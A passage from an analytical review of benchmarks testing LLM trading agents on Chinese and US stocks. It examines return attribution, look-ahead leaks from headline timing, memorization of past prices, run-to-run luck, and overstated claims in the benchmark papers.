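| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | +39.5 | +27.5 | −61.9 | 5.1 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 | 10 |

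Five models beat the index, but nine of the ten had negative selection alpha. All ten earned at least 11 points from style, so an investor who looked only at returns would have credited the leading models with stock-picking skill they did not show.

Zhu and colleagues also say that the two rankings diverge sharply, which is an overstatement. The largest difference is for GPT-5.5, which is second on return and sixth on selection. Its median run returned 61.3%, but the parts of its return, averaged across runs, add up to only 36.9 points, so at least one other run went much worse. If both rankings use averages across runs, GPT-5.5 is fifth on return, and no model moves by more than two places. The models had fairly similar gains from the market and from style, so most of the difference in their returns came from selection. Ranking these agents by return therefore gives nearly the same order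 as ranking them by selection, though their returns make their stock picking look far better than it was.

The order among the leaders means little, however. Wang's US benchmark, which splits returns in a similar way, has a standard error of about 7 points a year, or about 11 points over KTD-Fin's 27 months. Claude's lead of 0.9 points over Qwen is far smaller than that, and the first four selection alphas are all indistinguishable from zero. The last four are much too low to be explained by noise of that size, even if their more active accounts were somewhat noisier.

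Part of those losses appears to be trading costs. The market and style figures contain no costs, but the parts add up to roughly what the accounts earned after costs, so the costs are presumably included in selection alpha. GLM-5.1 bought and sold shares worth about 100 times its account each year. At an average of 10 basis points, that cost it about 22 points over the whole period, roughly a third of its negative alpha. The same calculation gives about 7 points for Claude and for Qwen, so before costs both may have picked stocks that were slightly better than average.

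### What counts as selection

The result also depends on the factors Zhu and colleagues chose. Their agents saw only prices and volumes, and the nine factors are built from the same data. If an agent bought recent winners because it judged that they would keep rising, its profit counts as style. This is the right treatment for an investor deciding whether to pay for an LLM, since a few lines of code could buy the same stocks. But most rules an agent could follow with this data also count as style, which leaves it little room to show selection skill.

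Selection alpha also includes the effects of factors that would normally count as exposures but that the model leaves out. The China factor model sold by MSCI, the index company that owns Barra, also includes industries, state ownership and data from company accounts. If an agent's fast-rising stocks were mostly chipmakers, KTD-Fin would attribute the chip industry's performance to the agent's stock picking. A different set of factors could easily change the sign of a selection alpha near zero, though it is less likely to turn an agent's alpha of −62 positive.

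### Against models trained on prices

Zhu and colleagues also ran 18 conventional forecasting models, from a linear regression to neural networks. They trained these models on Chinese share prices up to 2022 and held back 2023 to check them. The models ranked stocks using the same nine factors, and the researchers then applied a fixed rule that limited purchases to the 20 highest-ranked stocks and avoided small, costly adjustments.

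| | Ten LLM agents | Eighteen trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Number that beat the CSI 300 | 5 | 14 |
| Median total return | 39% | 55% |
| Median Sharpe ratio | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Median largest drawdown | 29% | 12% |

The best trained model, SFM, returned 86.6%, almost the same as Qwen's 85.3%. But its largest drawdown was 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen, and its Sharpe ratio was 2.02, compared with 1.13. Both returns are the best of several attempts in the same market, so neither is a good guide to future returns. The medians are more informative, and they are clearly better for the trained models.

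Both the trained models and the LLM agents favoured shares that had risen over the past year and were near their 52-week highs, but the trained models chose stocks with low volatility, while the LLM agents preferred volatile ones that had moved recently. This probably explains much of the difference in drawdown. Zhu and colleagues did not publish the three-way split for the trained models, whose profits may also come mostly from style. People designed the trained models' portfolio rule, whereas the LLM agents had to decide for themselves how many stocks to hold and how often to trade. The comparison shows that an investor with only price data had cheaper and steadier options than an LLM, but it does not show which group was better at forecasting.

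### What the masked test leaves out

KTD-Fin's agents traded shares in large companies using only numbers, without the text that LLMs interpret best. The strongest evidence of LLMs' forecasting skill so far comes from headlines about small companies. KTD-Fin also covers only one market, during a period when it rose by more than a third. The agents give a reason for every order, but KTD-Fin does not check whether the evidence supports that reason, a check that *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) makes for Chinese shares in real time.

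Hiding names may also remove knowledge that an investor could legitimately use. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, measured this loss on earnings calls from after the models' training cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized the outcomes. They asked GPT-4o-mini how likely each company was to have its credit rating cut within a year. Its answers predicted downgrades better when it read the original text than a masked version. Original headlines also predicted returns better than masked ones, whereas Glasserman and Lin had found that masking helped.

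KTD-Fin keeps the numbers intact and has no text to misread, so hiding names and dates probably loses less information here than it does in an earnings call. Still, its agents could not use the fact that a company was a bank, which any investor would have known in 2024. A fair test of that knowledge would give the agents real names and run entirely after their training cutoffs.

A masked test that included news produced a more favourable result. In *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, Jeon and Lee (2026) had four LLM agents score S&P 500 stocks from anonymised prices and headlines. Two other programs, trained on data up to September 2024, used the scores to build a portfolio. From January to August 2025, the portfolio returned 32%, compared with 9% for an S&P 500 fund, and its Sharpe ratio was 1.40, compared with 0.64. But over just 145 trading days, a Sharpe ratio of 1.40 implies a t-statistic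 of only about 1.1. The system's ratio was still 1.14 without the LLM scores, so about two-thirds of its Sharpe ratio advantage over the index came from its other components. The portfolio was also nearly twice as volatile as the index, and Jeon and Lee did not separate the effects of style exposure and stock selection.

Newer models have not clearly done better on Chinese shares. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, write trading programs instead of choosing stocks day by day. The models could test up to five versions on data from 2022 and 2023, and the benchmark then ran one final version on data from 2024. Only one of 38 combinations of model and reasoning effort beat an equal-weighted portfolio of all the stocks, returning 18.4% against 17.1%, although the portfolio's figure includes no trading costs. Astra's highest-scoring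 program returned 10.7%. It held cash on 75% of days because it bought shares only when the typical stock had risen over both the past week and the past month. It avoided a 30% fall in early 2024 but also missed most of the recovery.

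## Three US markets replayed with news by publication time: rta-bench-1

KTD-Fin's agents traded without news, so their results can't show whether reading headlines helps. The agents in Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, receive each headline only after the minute it was published. Wang's November 2026 preprint reports 91 runs by six small to mid-size models in three US markets. None of the runs had a significant alpha, and the agents did about as well without the headlines.

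The three periods are 2020 (a crash and rebound), 2022 (a bear market) and 2026 up to early November (a rising market). SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, returned 17.2% in the first, −18.6% in the second and 12.1% in the third. All three tests use the same 56 large companies, with weekly decisions, orders filled at the next market open, and trading costs included.

Each run tests one model over one period. In 48 runs the agent traded blind, with aliases in place of company names and no dates. In the other 43 it saw the real tickers and dates. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna accounts for 36 runs, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash for 24, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B for 18, and three Claude models from Anthropic for the remaining 13. Llama made at most 20 trades in a run and usually bought one stock and held it, so the findings about active trading come from the other five models.

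### Evening headlines at afternoon prices

US companies often publish their results after the stock market closes at 4 p.m. Suppose a share closes at $100, the company reports strong earnings at 4:30 p.m., and the share opens at $104 the next morning. A backtest that matches headlines to prices by calendar date pairs the report with the $100 close. If the trading rule being tested can also buy at that close, it gains $4 a share, although anyone who had read the report would have paid about $104.

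Wang shows the size of this error with a simple headline rule. When headlines were matched by calendar date, the rule earned an average of 32.0 basis points per trade. When each headline counted only from its publication time, it lost an average of 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close, which the calendar-date backtest let the rule use before they were published.

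The error makes whole categories of news look profitable. Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna sort headlines into eleven types and label each as good, bad or neutral. With calendar dates and closing prices, bad earnings news seemed to predict a further move of 0.79% in the expected direction by the next day's close, relative to SPY (t = 3.0). With publication times and opening prices, the move was 0.08% (t = 0.6). Across 22 combinations of type and direction, significant results fell from five to none. Results for news about earnings and companies' own forecasts changed most, because nearly 40% of those headlines come out after the close.

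Seeing a headline early adds little profit if the order still fills at the next open. When Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash the evening's headlines too early but still filled their orders at the opening price, their returns were 1.4 percentage points lower than without the early headlines (95% interval −4.4 to +1.9). In the stocks with an evening headline, their decisions earned nothing over the next five days. The same decisions would have earned 0.53% if the orders had filled at the earlier closing price, though that gain is not statistically significant. Most of the false profit therefore comes from combining an early headline with an outdated price.

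*When Alpha Disappears* (2026) introduces a benchmark to separate such effects by changing one timing rule at a time while keeping the data, model, costs and portfolio rule fixed. According to Wang, some timing rules inflate results and others barely affect them.

Wang also built an automatic check for leaks. The program replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, replays the agent's recorded replies, and checks that nothing the agent saw up to that day has changed. When Wang planted leaks to test the program, the original version missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs because the agent made no decisions on any of the chosen days. After Wang moved the checks to decision days, they caught all 48 planted leaks.

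Prices also react quickly to news that a trader can legitimately use, but how quickly is less certain. In 2026, after earnings and forecast news published outside trading hours, the 56 stocks moved 1.48% in the expected direction by the next day's close, with 0.83 percentage points of that move coming in roughly the first hour. Wang concludes that the move remaining an hour after a headline is too small to measure. For this group, however, a trader who waited an hour would still have made 0.55% after costs, with a t-statistic of 1.97. The data cover less than a year, so it is unclear whether a faster agent could profit from such news.

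### What the models remembered

Wang tested the models' memory by asking them how a named stock had moved over a named period, without giving them any market data. For 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). A rank correlation is 1 if the guesses put the moves in the right order and about 0 if they are random. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for Llama.

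For moves after its training cutoff, GPT-5.6 Luna's correlation was 0.25. That figure can't come from memory, so it must reflect luck or general ideas about which stocks do well. These may also explain some of the 0.69, but the difference between the two correlations is good evidence that the model had memorized moves from 2022.

This memory did not improve GPT-5.6 Luna's 20-day forecasts, which were no better when Wang added the real names to the same market data. Agents that saw names while trading earned 1.3 points more on average than blind agents, but they also held more stock, and their beta was higher in 38 of 43 pairs of runs. Significant alphas were no more common among them than among the blind agents.

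Memory did help in a different task. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) used the same data to test whether agents could trade profitably just before companies announced earnings. On announcements before its training cutoff, a Gemini 3.5 Flash agent earned 32.6 basis points per announcement when it saw the company's name and 1.4 when it didn't. After the cutoff, the agent that saw names lost 25.5 basis points. The pre-cutoff gain has a t-statistic of 3.71, which is high even for the best of several dozen variants. For the other three models that traded every announcement, hiding the name changed the result by no more than 7 basis points.

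Memory also helped GPT-5.6 Luna with these announcements. Given only a ticker and the dates, it got the direction right for 59.2% of the announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. The first rate is well above chance, but the drop is less informative because there were only 137 later announcements and the two rates differ by about 1.2 standard errors. Still, predicting the direction of one announcement seems to draw on memory in a way that managing a portfolio does not, so a model that shows no benefit from memory in one backtest may benefit in another.

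### Returns, exposure and a trend rule

The table gives each model's average return in its blind runs, along with three simple alternatives. The equal-weight portfolio holds all 56 stocks.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.9% | −3.7% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.7% | −8.4% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.9% | −5.3% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 0.4% | 8.1% |
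| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7.4% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| Trend following | 67.4% | −5.9% | 19.0% |
| Equal-weight portfolio | 40.1% | −12.4% | 11.4% |
| SPY | 17.2% | −18.6% | 12.1% |

All six models beat SPY in 2022, but on an average day that year they had only 44% of the account in stocks. Keeping so much of the account out of stocks held back their returns in 2026, when they had 57% in stocks and every model's average trailed SPY.

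Once Wang accounts for exposure to the market, size, growth and momentum, none of the 91 runs has a significant alpha in either direction. The standard error is about 7 points a year, so even a true alpha of 7% would usually not be significant in a single run. The average alpha over all runs is more informative, at −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

That interval is probably too narrow. Wang calculated it by resampling the 18 combinations of model and period, but these cover only three markets, and luck affects the results of the six models in each market in much the same way because they trade the same stocks in the same year.

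Exposures account for 78% of the return in the median run. To calculate this share, Wang adds up the parts of a return, ignoring their signs. For example, if the market contributed 5 points, growth 2 and alpha −2, the exposures' share would be 7 out of 9, or 78%.

Wang reads the negative average alpha as a sign that the agents' stock choices added nothing and may have cost them money. But the regression can't isolate stock choices, because it estimates one constant exposure for the whole period. An agent that sells during a fall and buys back after the recovery lowers its alpha even if it picked average stocks. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash had their worst or nearly worst average alphas in 2020, at −8.4% and −9.2% a year, and both moved heavily into cash that spring.

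The trend-following rule, which buys and sells when moving averages of the price cross, made more than any agent in 2020 and 2026, but in 2022 it lost more than five of the six models did. The comparison favors the rule in two ways. First, Wang tested five textbook rules, and picking out the best one afterwards gives it an advantage, just as publishing only the best of five prompts would for a model. The other four rules made between −6.5% and 4.9% in 2026, less than four of the six models did. Second, the stocks tested are those of companies that are among the largest today, and many of them became large through the kind of long rise that a trend rule exploits.

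### Selling near the bottom

The agents handled the 2020 crash badly, avoiding part of the fall but missing much of the recovery. When the market peaked on 19 February, the agents had an average of 69% of their money in stocks. By 23 March, the day prices bottomed out, that share had dropped to 14%. It had risen to just 42% by the end of June, although most of the rebound had already happened.

This was a single crash, and selling would have been right if prices had kept falling. But the agents showed a similar pattern when Wang let three models sell short in a separate test with nine stocks and index funds. In 2022, when prices fell for most of the year, short selling raised returns by 9.0 points. In 2020 it lowered them by 14.4 points, because the agents shorted shares after the crash and those shares then rose.

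Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also found persistently bad timing in LLM trading agents in *RetailAgent*. The pattern held across several model families and after allowing for how much stock the agents held. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of an agent's recorded actions, so the losses came from when the agents acted.

### How much luck a single run contains

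Two blind runs of GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026 had the same seed but returned 1.5% and 16.1%. A developer who had made only the second run could have reported that the model beat SPY by 4 percentage points.

This gap was unusually large, but Wang found that runs of the same model and period differed by an average of 5.2 points with different seeds and 5.4 points with the same seed. The seed in rta-bench-1 sets only the aliases in the blind runs, so it doesn't control the model's random choice of words. Wang had also changed the code slightly between some of the same-seed runs, which may have added to the difference.

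If the returns follow a bell curve, an average gap of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points between runs. With three runs of each model, the difference between two models' averages would have a standard error of about 3.8 points, so only gaps above roughly 7.5 points would be statistically significant. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 19 runs of each model, and even then the ranking would apply only to that year.

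Other agents vary by different amounts. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that a model trading directly can have a Sharpe ratio anywhere from −1 to +2 on identical data, even at temperature zero. In *EvolveTrade* (2026), two simple agents using GPT-5-mini had standard deviations of only 0.15 to 0.66 points across three runs of a single month. If the monthly differences were independent, the standard deviations over a year would be about 0.5 to 2.3 points, at most half the spread in rta-bench-1. Three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well, but the difference between the two papers suggests that developers need to measure the variation of their own agent.

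### The agents' trades against random ones

The agents made 9,101 purchases and sales. For each one, Wang swapped the stock for a random stock from the same sector on the same day and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent with no skill would, on average, rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions.

The runs averaged the 54th percentile, which is consistent with no skill because the standard error would be about 3 percentile points even if all 91 runs were independent. When Wang swapped the stocks in whole portfolios and kept each position's size, the average was the 48th percentile. This comparison also removes the advantage of the stock list, because the random portfolios draw on the same 56 companies.

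Wang adds that the agents sold too early, because the stocks they sold beat SPY by an average of 0.32% over the next five days (t = 2.2). The stock list is a more likely explanation for this gain, since nearly any choice from a list of today's largest companies would have tended to beat the index in past years. After 20 days, the stocks the agents had sold were 0.94% ahead of SPY, and those they had bought were 1.01% ahead.

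Wang avoids this problem in the follow-up paper by comparing each stock with the average of all 56. Of 88 combinations of news type, direction and holding period, 14 seemed to predict returns when measured against SPY, but only 4 did against the 56-stock average, about as many as chance would produce.

### Taking the headlines away

The five active models were more likely to buy stocks with positive news, as measured by a score in the prompt. The score adds up the positive and negative words in each stock's recent headlines, using a fixed word list. It had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with the stock's return over SPY in the next five days.

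To find out whether the headlines helped, Wang reran GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash with three changes to the news:

- No news: the prompt contained only prices, indicators and the state of the account.
- Swapped news: each stock with news received another stock's headlines and score, with the alias changed to match.
- Calendar-date news: the agent also saw the evening's headlines before it made its decision.

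Each version had 18 runs (two models, three periods, three seeds), which Wang paired with ordinary runs. The table shows the average difference from the ordinary runs in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Change to the news | Total return | Five-day return per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No news | −0.3 (−3.4 to +2.7) | +0.09 (−0.08 to +0.24) |
| Swapped news | −2.2 (−5.3 to +1.1) | +0.15 (−0.05 to +0.38) |
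| Calendar-date news | −1.4 (−4.4 to +1.9) | +0.05 (−0.08 to +0.19) |

Removing the headlines or swapping them with those of other companies had no measurable effect on returns, although the agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their ordinary decisions. If the agents had profited from the headlines, both changes should have lowered returns. Swapping keeps the amount and style of the news the same, so it tests whether the agents benefited from news about the right company.

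The total returns do not rule out a benefit from the news of a few points a year, which would matter to an investor. The results per decision set a tighter limit. The agents' decisions were slightly better on average without the right headlines, and the intervals are consistent with a benefit from the news of at most about 0.08 points per decision.

Headlines did not help the agents avoid bad stocks either. With news in the prompt, the agents sold 31.4% of the holdings that had just had a bad headline. They sold almost as many, 31.2%, when Wang hid the news, presumably because the price already reflected it.

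These tests remove the headlines and the word-list score together, so they can't show whether a useless score cancelled out some benefit from the headlines. In another experiment, Wang removed GPT-5.6 Luna's headlines but kept the score, and the return fell by 9.5 points on average. This is weak evidence that the headlines help, because the experiment had only six pairs of runs on nine stocks and index funds, and the interval for the change in return runs from −24.5 to +0.9 points.

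The headlines did contain a small signal when GPT-5.6 Luna rated their tone. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.021 with the next day's return (t = 2.5), compared with 0.005 for a word list. But the ranking changed so much from day to day that a trading cost of 2.7 basis points per order would have wiped out the gain. Lopez-Lira and Tang's portfolio similarly earned its profit from small companies and nothing from the largest ones.

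### What the agents did well

The agents followed instructions much better than they picked stocks. In prompt experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna, Wang added a rule to keep at least 30% of the account in cash when the market looked uncertain or weak. The average share held in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points, with a drop in all six pairs of runs, and the largest drawdown was 9.4 percentage points smaller.

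The agent did not apply such rules precisely, though. When Wang told it to keep at least 30% in cash at all times, its share in stocks fell by 36.7 points. An agent that can't borrow would need to cut its stock holdings by at most 30 points to comply.

Holding more cash raised returns in 2022, when the market fell, and lowered them in 2020, when it rebounded. The permanent 30% rule added 11.9 points in 2022 and subtracted 21.4 in 2020. None of the rules improved the choice of stocks. In an earlier trial with three models, four risk rules raised returns by an average of 7.3 points, but the same rules lowered them by 7.5 in the later experiments. Neither difference is significant. An owner can use the prompt to control how much risk an agent takes.

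### How far the result extends

Wang alone designed the benchmark, ran it and wrote the paper. Wang kept all the model replies, and replaying them through the backtest reproduces the recorded trades in all 91 runs. This guards against errors in the reported returns, but independent researchers would still need to test the choice of stocks, periods and prompts.

The models are also not the strongest available. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Luna as the fast, low-cost member of the family and Sol as the flagship. Anthropic built Claude Haiku 5.5 for tasks such as classification and summarization, according to CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO*. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model, had the best overall record of the six, with alphas of 3.6%, −0.5% and 1.8% a year in its three blind runs. Each alpha has a standard error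 of several points, so the results don't establish skill, but they leave open the possibility that stronger models would do better. KTD-Fin included flagship models, and they showed no clear skill at picking Chinese stocks.

It is hard to gain an advantage from news about large US companies, because so many investors follow them. The weekly schedule makes it harder still, because an agent that sees only the last 72 hours of headlines misses much of the week's news. The ablations show that this small selection of headlines didn't help, but they don't rule out that news could help an LLM trade.

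The follow-up paper replaces the weekly schedule with decisions made when news should matter most. Wang tested five models on 598 earnings announcements and on 409 occasions when a stock fell at least 3% on bad news, though one of the models ran only on recent events. Before each earnings announcement, the agents predicted how the shares would react. They got the direction right 47.3% to 54.5% of the time, and most of them simply bought. Buying before every announcement earned 71.2 basis points per announcement in 2020 but lost 32.6 in 2026, and the agents' returns rose and fell with it. A simple statistical model given the same numbers but no text did at least as well as every agent.

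When a stock fell on bad news, the agents had to judge whether the market had overreacted. A Gemini 3.5 Flash agent that saw the companies' names decided that it had in 368 of 385 cases and bought 96% of the stocks. Over the next 20 trading days, its purchases beat the 56-stock average by 1.10%, compared with 0.94% for buying every fallen stock. No agent's picks did reliably better than buying them all. Deciding at the right moment and reasoning through the news in several steps therefore gave these models no advantage, at least among large companies.

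## Trading after the training cutoff: StockBench, LiveTradeBench and similar benchmarks

Hiding names and dates, as in KTD-Fin and Wang's blind runs, also hides facts that any investor could have used. Researchers can leave the real names in if the test covers only months after the models' training cutoffs. In several tests of this kind, some agents beat buy-and-hold. But the tests lasted only two to four months, and the researchers did not adjust returns for market exposure.

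### Replaying recent months or trading live

One option is to backtest models on recent data, as *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) did with 13 models on the months from March to June 2025. Ten of them came out in July or August 2025, just after the test period ended, so the test relies heavily on their stated training cutoffs being accurate. Newer models may have trained on text from those months, so Chen, Yao and colleagues plan to keep replacing the data with more recent months.

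The other option is to let agents trade with simulated money as the market moves. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models this way. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, which compares four agent designs. AStockArena, the live test of Chinese shares by Liu and colleagues, followed in 2026. Models can't have memorized the outcomes of a live test, but the test can't be repeated. Researchers could still run several copies of each model side by side to see how much luck affects the results, but none of these three papers reports doing so.

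| Benchmark | Type | Trading days | Runs per model | Trading costs | Sharpe ratio needed for t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StockBench | Replay | 82 | 3 | None | 3.5 |
| LiveTradeBench | Live | 50 | 1 | None | 4.5 |
| Agent Market Arena | Live | About 42 | 1 per design | None | 4.9 |
| AStockArena | Live | 82 | 1 | Commission and tax | 3.5 |

The last column gives the annualised Sharpe ratio at which an account's average return would be significantly above zero.

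### StockBench: most models slightly ahead

Each StockBench agent starts with $100,000 in cash and trades the 20 highest-weighted stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies. Every trading day, it goes through four steps:

1. It looks over all 20 stocks. For each one, it sees the opening price, its own position and recent trades, and up to five news articles from the previous 48 hours.
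2. It picks some stocks to study further and receives figures such as their market value, price-to-earnings ratio and dividend yield.
3. It decides whether to increase, reduce or keep each position.
4. The program converts the dollar amounts into shares at the opening price. If the orders cost more than the account can pay, the agent has to revise them.

The agent trades at a price it has already seen, which gives it a slight advantage. Buy-and-hold puts equal amounts into the 20 stocks on the first day. The table shows averages over three runs. The Sortino ratio, given here as a daily figure, is like the Sharpe ratio but counts only the volatility of losses.

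| Model | Return | Largest drawdown | Sortino ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 2.5% | 14.9% | 0.0309 |
| Qwen3-235B-Ins | 2.4% | 11.2% | 0.0299 |
| GLM-4.5 | 2.3% | 13.7% | 0.0295 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 14.2% | 0.0245 |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 2.1% | 13.5% | 0.0255 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 0.0420 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.9% | 13.2% | 0.0267 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.1% | 14.1% | 0.0210 |
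| Buy-and-hold | 0.4% | 15.2% | 0.0155 |
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 13.1% | 0.0132 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.2% | 13.9% | 0.0137 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | 14.1% | 0.0144 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.9% | 14.0% | 0.0156 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −2.8% | 14.4% | −0.0069 |

The March 2026 version of the paper contradicts itself about this table. The abstract says most agents "struggle to outperform" buy-and-hold, and the introduction says most fail on both return and risk-adjusted return. But the results section concludes that most models beat buy-and-hold, and the table supports this: eight of the 13 models had a higher return, nine had a higher Sortino ratio, and all 13 had a smaller drawdown.

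However, the eight leads are only 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points before trading costs. If an agent traded a tenth of its account each day at 5 basis points per order, costs would reduce its return by about 0.4 points over the period. If these agents' returns varied as much as those in Wang's benchmark, the standard error of alpha over 82 days would be about 4 points, which is larger than any of the leads.

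Chen, Yao and colleagues see the smaller drawdowns as evidence that the agents manage risk well. But every agent starts in cash, and prices fell in the first weeks of the test, so an agent that was merely slow to invest could get part of its advantage over buy-and-hold by luck. An agent that kept 10% of its money in cash while the stocks fell 15.2%, then invested everything at the low, would have a drawdown of 13.7% and finish up 2.2%, compared with 0.4% for buy-and-hold. GLM-4.5 had a drawdown of 13.7% and finished up 2.3%.

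A second comparison, with fewer models, fits the claim about risk even less well. Every agent did worse than buy-and-hold from January to April 2025, when the market fell, but most did better from May to August, when it rose. GPT-OSS-120B went from the bottom of the ranking to the top. If the agents were good at limiting losses, they should have done best against buy-and-hold when the market fell.

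Returns also varied considerably between runs of the same model. With 20 stocks, the standard deviation between runs was 1.7 percentage points for Kimi-K2 and 3.9 for GPT-OSS-120B, so an average of three runs has a standard error of about 1.0 and 2.3 points, respectively. The paper gives GPT-OSS-120B's return with 20 stocks as −0.9%, −0.4% and −1.2% in three different experiments.

This variation makes two of the paper's smaller findings hard to rely on:

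- Removing the news lowered Kimi-K2's return from 1.9% to 1.4%, and removing the company data as well lowered it to 0.6%. Chen, Yao and colleagues conclude that both sources help. But these differences are about as large as the standard errors, and GPT-OSS-120B returned −1.2% with or without news.
- They also conclude that agents do worse when they have more stocks to manage. Kimi-K2 returned −4.6% with 5 stocks, 3.2% with 10, 1.9% with 20 and −0.5% with 30. Each list contains different companies, so without a buy-and-hold return for each one, the results may simply show which companies did well.

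### LiveTradeBench: 50 days in a rising market

In LiveTradeBench, models could divide their money between cash and 15 large US stocks, including Nvidia and Coca-Cola. Once a day, each model received recent prices, its own past allocations, and headlines with short summaries from the previous three days. It replied with the percentage of its money to put in each asset, and the program made the necessary trades. The models could not sell short, and cash earned no interest.

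All 21 accounts made money between 18 August and 24 October 2025. Returns ranged from 1.78% for a reasoning version of Qwen3 to 6.25% for GPT-4.1, with a median of 3.55%. The prompt told the models to try to beat a baseline such as an equal-weight portfolio of the available stocks, but the paper does not report what such a portfolio earned. The S&P 500 rose 5.3% before dividends over the same period, from about 6,450 to 6,792. Only GPT-4.1 and o3 clearly beat that, while GPT-5 roughly matched it.

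GPT-4.1 had an annualised Sharpe ratio of 2.64, which would be excellent over several years. But the test lasted only 50 days, so the ratio implies a t-statistic of about 1.2, even though GPT-4.1 was the best of 21 models and the market was rising.

The agents' cash holdings probably explain part of the shortfall against the index. In late August, the average cash share fell from 17% to 7.5% within four trading days, during a rally in technology stocks. On 10 October, Tesla fell by more than 5% and Nvidia by more than 4%, and every account lost money. Most agents then moved more money into cash, but the market recovered within two weeks. Wang's agents made the same mistake on a larger scale in 2020.

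Yu, Li and You tested whether the agents' decisions contained any information by replacing each day's portfolio with the one from several days earlier. If the decisions used current news well, the older portfolios should earn less. In the stock market, a two-day delay raised the average return by 0.03 points, but longer delays lowered it. Yu, Li and You conclude that the agents were not guessing.

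But the formula in the paper also shortens the test. For a 16-day delay, it drops 16 days at each end, which leaves 18 of the 50 days. In a rising market, a shorter test lowers the total return even if the decisions are worthless. To isolate the effect of using old decisions, both portfolios would have to cover the same days.

### Do better chatbots make better traders?

Yu, Li and You also compared the returns with the models' scores on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous chatbots gave the better answer. The scores barely predicted stock returns, with a rank correlation of 0.054.

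LiveTradeBench concludes too firmly that strong general ability does not lead to strong trading performance. With only 21 models, the 95% interval for the correlation between the two runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.5, which includes a moderate positive relationship.

The returns may also be mostly luck. Their standard deviation across the 21 models was 1.3 points. In StockBench, Kimi-K2's returns had a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs, which is also about 1.3 when scaled from 82 days to 50. If LiveTradeBench's agents varied as much from run to run, chance could account for all the differences between models. The ranking would then correlate only weakly with other measures of the models, even if better models do trade slightly better.

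LiveTradeBench also ran the same models on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The correlation with LMArena scores there was −0.38, which is also not statistically significant with 21 models. Only four models made money, and returns ranged from −57.6% to 20.5%. GPT-4.1, which had the highest return on stocks, lost 33.7%. The models' Sharpe ratios in the two markets were almost uncorrelated, which could mean that the markets need different skills or that luck decided both rankings.

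StockBench's ranking also looks unrelated to general ability. GPT-5 finished behind the far smaller Qwen3-30B-Think, though by only 1.8 points. StockBench and LiveTradeBench both report that models trained to reason at length have no advantage in trading. LiveTradeBench's own results are more mixed, since o3, one of the reasoning models it names, had the second-highest stock return of the 21 models.

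### Agent Market Arena: one stock, twenty answers

Agent Market Arena tested four agent designs, each with five models, on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025. An agent manages one asset at a time and decides each day whether to buy, sell or hold. A sell counts as a short position.

InvestorAgent is a single agent that keeps a memory of past decisions. TradeAgent divides the work among several roles, as TradingAgents does. DeepFundAgent combines news and technical analysis with a record of its past portfolios, and HedgeFundAgent has sixteen sub-agents, some of which imitate famous investors. The table shows their returns on Tesla, whose shares rose 46.88%.

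| Model | InvestorAgent | TradeAgent | DeepFundAgent | HedgeFundAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.01% | −4.25% | 13.89% | −29.15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.83% | −38.72% | −5.52% | −29.15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.57% | 21.91% | −8.04% | −29.15% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11.55% | −6.62% | −15.43% | −29.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.91% | −5.43% | −6.96% | −29.15% |

With TradeAgent, results ranged from a loss of 38.72% to a gain of 21.91% depending on the model. GPT-4.1 had both the best and the worst result in the table, in two different designs, so testing it in only one design could have given a misleading picture of its trading ability.

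Results this far apart can easily arise by chance when agents trade a single volatile stock. An agent that chose at random each day whether to buy or short Tesla would have had returns with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points over the two months. Shorting it every day would have lost roughly a third of the account, so GPT-4.1's loss probably reflects one wrong view of Tesla held for weeks, which would make its forty daily decisions little more informative than one.

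The accounts don't seem to cover the same number of days. The length of each test can be calculated from the total and annualised returns in the paper, using its formula for annualising. For TradeAgent on Tesla, this gives about 14 trading days with GPT-4o and 43 with GPT-4.1.

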